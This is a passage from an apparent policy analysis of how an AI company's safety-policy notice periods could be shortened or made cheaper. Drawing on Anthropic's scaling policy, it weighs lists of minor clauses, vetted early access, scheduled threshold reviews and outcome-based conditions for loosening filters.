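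Adding reviewers would improve a notice rule more than shortening the notice period. If outside experts had access to the evidence from the start and *τ* fell from 20 days to 10, the best period for a harm of $5 billion would fall from 23 days to 19. The public would be safer despite the shorter wait, and the net benefit would rise from $147 million to about $250 million.

### Ways to make the wait cheaper

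The most obvious way to save time is a shorter notice period for minor clauses. In the model, a loosening that could do only $1 billion of harm should not wait at all. Anthropic's testing interval might have qualified in 2024, when its models were far from the thresholds. But someone has to decide which clauses are minor, and Anthropic used that word for the 2025 change that narrowed its protection against insiders. A closed list written in advance would be safer than a judgement made when the company wants the change. It could cover publication dates and report formats, with 14 days' notice instead of 60. The list would have to be short, and delaying such changes does little harm anyway, so this would help less than it seems to.

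Giving vetted users early access would prevent more of the loss, because they lose most from the wait. A company could keep the old filter for the general public during the notice period and let hospitals or university laboratories use the new one. Anthropic already allows trusted users exemptions from some of its filters, and its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. If such access halved the daily loss from delay, the best notice period in the model would be about 14 days longer, provided it was already above zero.

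The company can give early access only if the old text already permits it. Otherwise, the exemption is itself a loosening and has to wait. Vetting also takes time and favours large institutions over students and small companies. A group of trusted users tends to grow, so the company should state in its notice how many people will have access and what they may do. Early access does not help when the rule concerns weight security or model training, because there are no users to give it to.

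Scheduled reviews of thresholds also reduce the losses from waiting, by revealing bad rules before a launch depends on them. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. At that point the company is busy, has a model that needs the safeguards, and has a strong interest in relaxing them. It would be better to review each threshold on a schedule, while preparing the company's regular Risk Reports. Anthropic could publish any proposed loosening with those reports, so that readers had its latest evidence when the notice period began.

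A review schedule can't reveal every fault in advance, because some appear only when a company tries to apply a threshold to a real model, as Anthropic found with its research threshold. The company still has to wait to fix those. A schedule might also encourage a company to propose changes simply because a review is due, though it would have to explain each one.

Companies can avoid some waits by writing the conditions for loosening into the original rule. The requirement then changes without an amendment once the conditions are met, and people have known about the change since the rule was published. Version 1.0 could have required tests every three months, then every six months once two full rounds had found every model far below the thresholds. If a later model came close, the interval would have returned to three months. That would have relieved the testing teams and addressed the critic's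 worry about more dangerous models.

This works only if outsiders can check the conditions. One of the two commitments to delay in version 3.4 ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, which is a judgement that nobody else can verify. An earlier clause let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. That was easier to check, but the company still decided how serious the risk was. (An emergency exception is a different device, for dangers that can't wait, not for rules that turn out to be too strict.)

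Conditions based on results are easier to write well than conditions based on circumstances. Anthropic could change Fable 5's biology filter quickly because its policy specified how robust the filters must be and left their design open. A company could go further and promise to narrow a filter only when outside testers find that the new version catches at least as many dangerous requests as the old one. Users would get the better filter as soon as it passed. If a new filter let through more harmless questions but missed more dangerous ones, it would fail the test, and the company would have to give notice and argue that the tradeoff was worthwhile.
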